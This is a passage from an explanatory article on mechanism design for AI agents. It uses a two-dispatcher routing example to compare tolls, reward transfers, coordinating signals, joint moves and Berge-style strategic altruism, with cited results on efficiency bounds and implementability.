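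Xu and colleagues object to maximizing the sum of everyone's rewards because the result can be very unfair. By that standard, they argue, a healthy person might have to give a kidney to a stranger, because the stranger gains more than the donor loses. In the fleet, one dispatcher's vans spend over an hour longer crossing the river than the other's. The dispatchers could fix this without changing the total by taking turns on the bridge. Where agents can't take turns, the designer has to decide how much inequality to accept for a better total.

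### Tolls, transfers, signals and joint moves

Unlike an altruism level, a toll can differ from road to road. For AI agents, the toll can be a term in the reward, so nobody pays money. Suppose the reward includes a 36-minute penalty for each use of the tunnel, the north road or the south road, which is roughly the best fixed toll for linear delays. With this penalty, one of two selfish dispatchers moves to the bridge and both stay on the direct roads, which is optimal. With 2,000 selfish vans, the average trip takes 2 hours and 39 minutes.

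Paccagnan and colleagues call such a toll local, because it depends only on the road's own delay function. A global toll can also depend on the rest of the network and on where drivers are going. With this information, the designer of the fleet could charge 63 minutes for the tunnel and nothing elsewhere, which leads to the optimum with either two dispatchers or 2,000 vans. But the designer would have to recalculate the toll whenever the network or the traffic changed.

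For steeper delays, Paccagnan and colleagues use a linear program to calculate the best local tolls. If a road's delay is ax² + bx + c, a fixed toll of 3a lowers the worst-case ratio from 9.58 to 5.33. The table shows that global information improves the guarantee only a little.

| Highest power in the delay | No toll | Fixed local toll | Local toll that varies with traffic | Global toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
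| 1 | 2.50 | 2.15 | 2.012 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 5.33 | 5.10 | 5 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 18.36 | 15.55 | 15 |
| 4 | 267.64 | 89.41 | 55.45 | 52 |

No local toll can bring the guarantee for linear delays below about 2.012. Paccagnan and colleagues show this with games in which each player picks one of several identical machines. Every machine gets the same toll, which changes neither the bad equilibrium nor the optimum in their example. A designer who needs to get closer to the optimum has to use more knowledge of the particular system.

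Reward transfers suit agents with different owners because each owner can decide whether to sign the agreement. But they produce the same weights as altruism, so they can create the same inefficient equilibria. If each dispatcher takes on a sixth of the other's costs, α is 0.2 and every pure equilibrium is optimal. If each takes on a third, α is 0.5 and the detours become stable.

Willis and colleagues avoid such traps by requiring cooperation to be each agent's best choice whatever the others do. No transfer of this kind can achieve that at the river, because one dispatcher should use the bridge only if the other uses the tunnel.

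The agents also have to keep their agreement. Willis and colleagues suggest legal contracts for companies, and also smart contracts, which are programs that make payments automatically. Another proposal has agents submit programs that act for them and can inspect or simulate each other before they commit. Agents sign a transfer contract only once, before they start, while a contract about actions has to specify what everyone will do in each situation.

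A coordinating signal can make altruism safer. Suppose a control centre tells one dispatcher to use the tunnel and the other to use the bridge, and both to take the direct roads. Selfish dispatchers would ignore the advice about the bridge. Dispatchers with α = 0.5 have no reason to deviate, so the average trip takes 2 hours and 33 minutes. In this case, a designer who can send a signal should also give the dispatchers some altruism.

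The signal has to come from someone who wants a good outcome. Chen and colleagues report a finding by Bradonjic and others about games in which each player picks one resource from a common list and delays are convex. The worst correlated equilibrium, in which players follow a mediator's private recommendations, can be worse than the worst Nash equilibrium by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of players. A careless or hostile mediator could therefore keep players in outcomes they would otherwise leave.

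The designer can also let agents change their choices together. If both dispatchers return to their direct roads at the same time, each saves its vans 75 minutes, so even selfish dispatchers would agree to it. However, the number of combinations to compare grows quickly with the number of agents. With four routes each, two dispatchers have 16 combinations and ten have more than a million. Checking only pairs of agents would reduce the total for ten dispatchers to 720, though it would miss improvements that require three or more agents to move together.

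Coordination among only some of the agents can also do harm. Chen and colleagues cite work by Hayrapetyan and others on groups of drivers who minimize their group's combined travel time. In some networks, the resulting equilibria have a higher total travel time than if every driver had acted alone. Total travel time could therefore rise if separate companies each coordinate their own fleets.

### Agents that serve only each other

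Altruism can also lie in how agents choose rather than in what they want. In a Berge equilibrium, an idea that goes back to the mathematician Claude Berge, each player's opponents are doing the best they can for that player, given the player's own choice. Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) call this strategic altruism in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*.

Under a weighted reward, an agent with α = 1 counts its own costs as much as anyone else's, while a strategic altruist ignores its own costs when it chooses. Also, in an ordinary equilibrium each player considers only its own change of strategy, while the Berge condition covers joint changes by all of a player's opponents.

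In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only Berge equilibrium, and there is no altruism level to set. The fleet, however, has a Berge equilibrium in which the average trip takes 4 hours and 21 minutes, longer than with selfish dispatchers or with any altruism level in the table. If one dispatcher takes the detour to the south road, the other helps most by staying off that road and taking its own detour. If both dispatchers use the bridge, neither can speed up the other's vans, so nobody moves to the empty tunnel.

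Savva and colleagues ask what a planner can achieve when people behave this way. The planner doesn't know people's preferences, but chooses the messages they can send and the outcome that follows from each combination of messages. These rules implement a social goal if, for every possible set of preferences, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the ones that meet the goal.

Savva and colleagues prove that if people may rank the outcomes in any strict order, strategic altruists can implement an efficient goal only if it is a dictatorship, which always gives one particular person their favourite. A goal is efficient here if it never selects an outcome when another would be better for everybody. Selfish players face this restriction only when there are two of them, and three or more can implement efficient goals that share power. Savva and colleagues also prove that selfish players can implement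 every goal that strategic altruists can. They call the loss of the goals that only selfish players can implement the altruism tax.

The economist Eric Maskin's king-maker rule shows where the difficulty comes from. Ann chooses either Bob or Cem, and that person picks the outcome. If everyone is selfish, the outcome can be Bob's favourite or Cem's. Suppose Bob's favourite is a, which Cem likes least, and Cem's favourite is b, which Ann likes least.

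Rules that did the same for strategic altruists would need one Berge equilibrium that leads to a and another that leads to b. Suppose Ann sends her message from the equilibrium that leads to b, and Cem sends his from the one that leads to a. Whatever the others do, Ann's message can't lead to anything she likes better than b, so the outcome must be b. For the same reason, Cem's message means the outcome must be a. The outcome can't be both, so no such rules exist.

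The theorem depends on allowing every possible ranking. Savva and colleagues give an exception for matching markets in which everyone would rather have any partner than stay single. In these markets, strategic altruists can implement the set of stable matchings, in which no two people prefer each other to their partners.

The theorem also doesn't cover weighted rewards. Savva and colleagues cite mostly positive results for people whose preferences include concern for others. In one, by Kucuksenel, more altruism brings the supply of public goods closer to the efficient level. The theorem seems most relevant to AI agents that represent different people whose wishes the designer can't observe. Voting and allocation rules that work for selfish agents might fail if each agent set aside its own user's interests to help the others. An operator that knows what all its agents should achieve doesn't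 face this problem and can choose the rewards directly.
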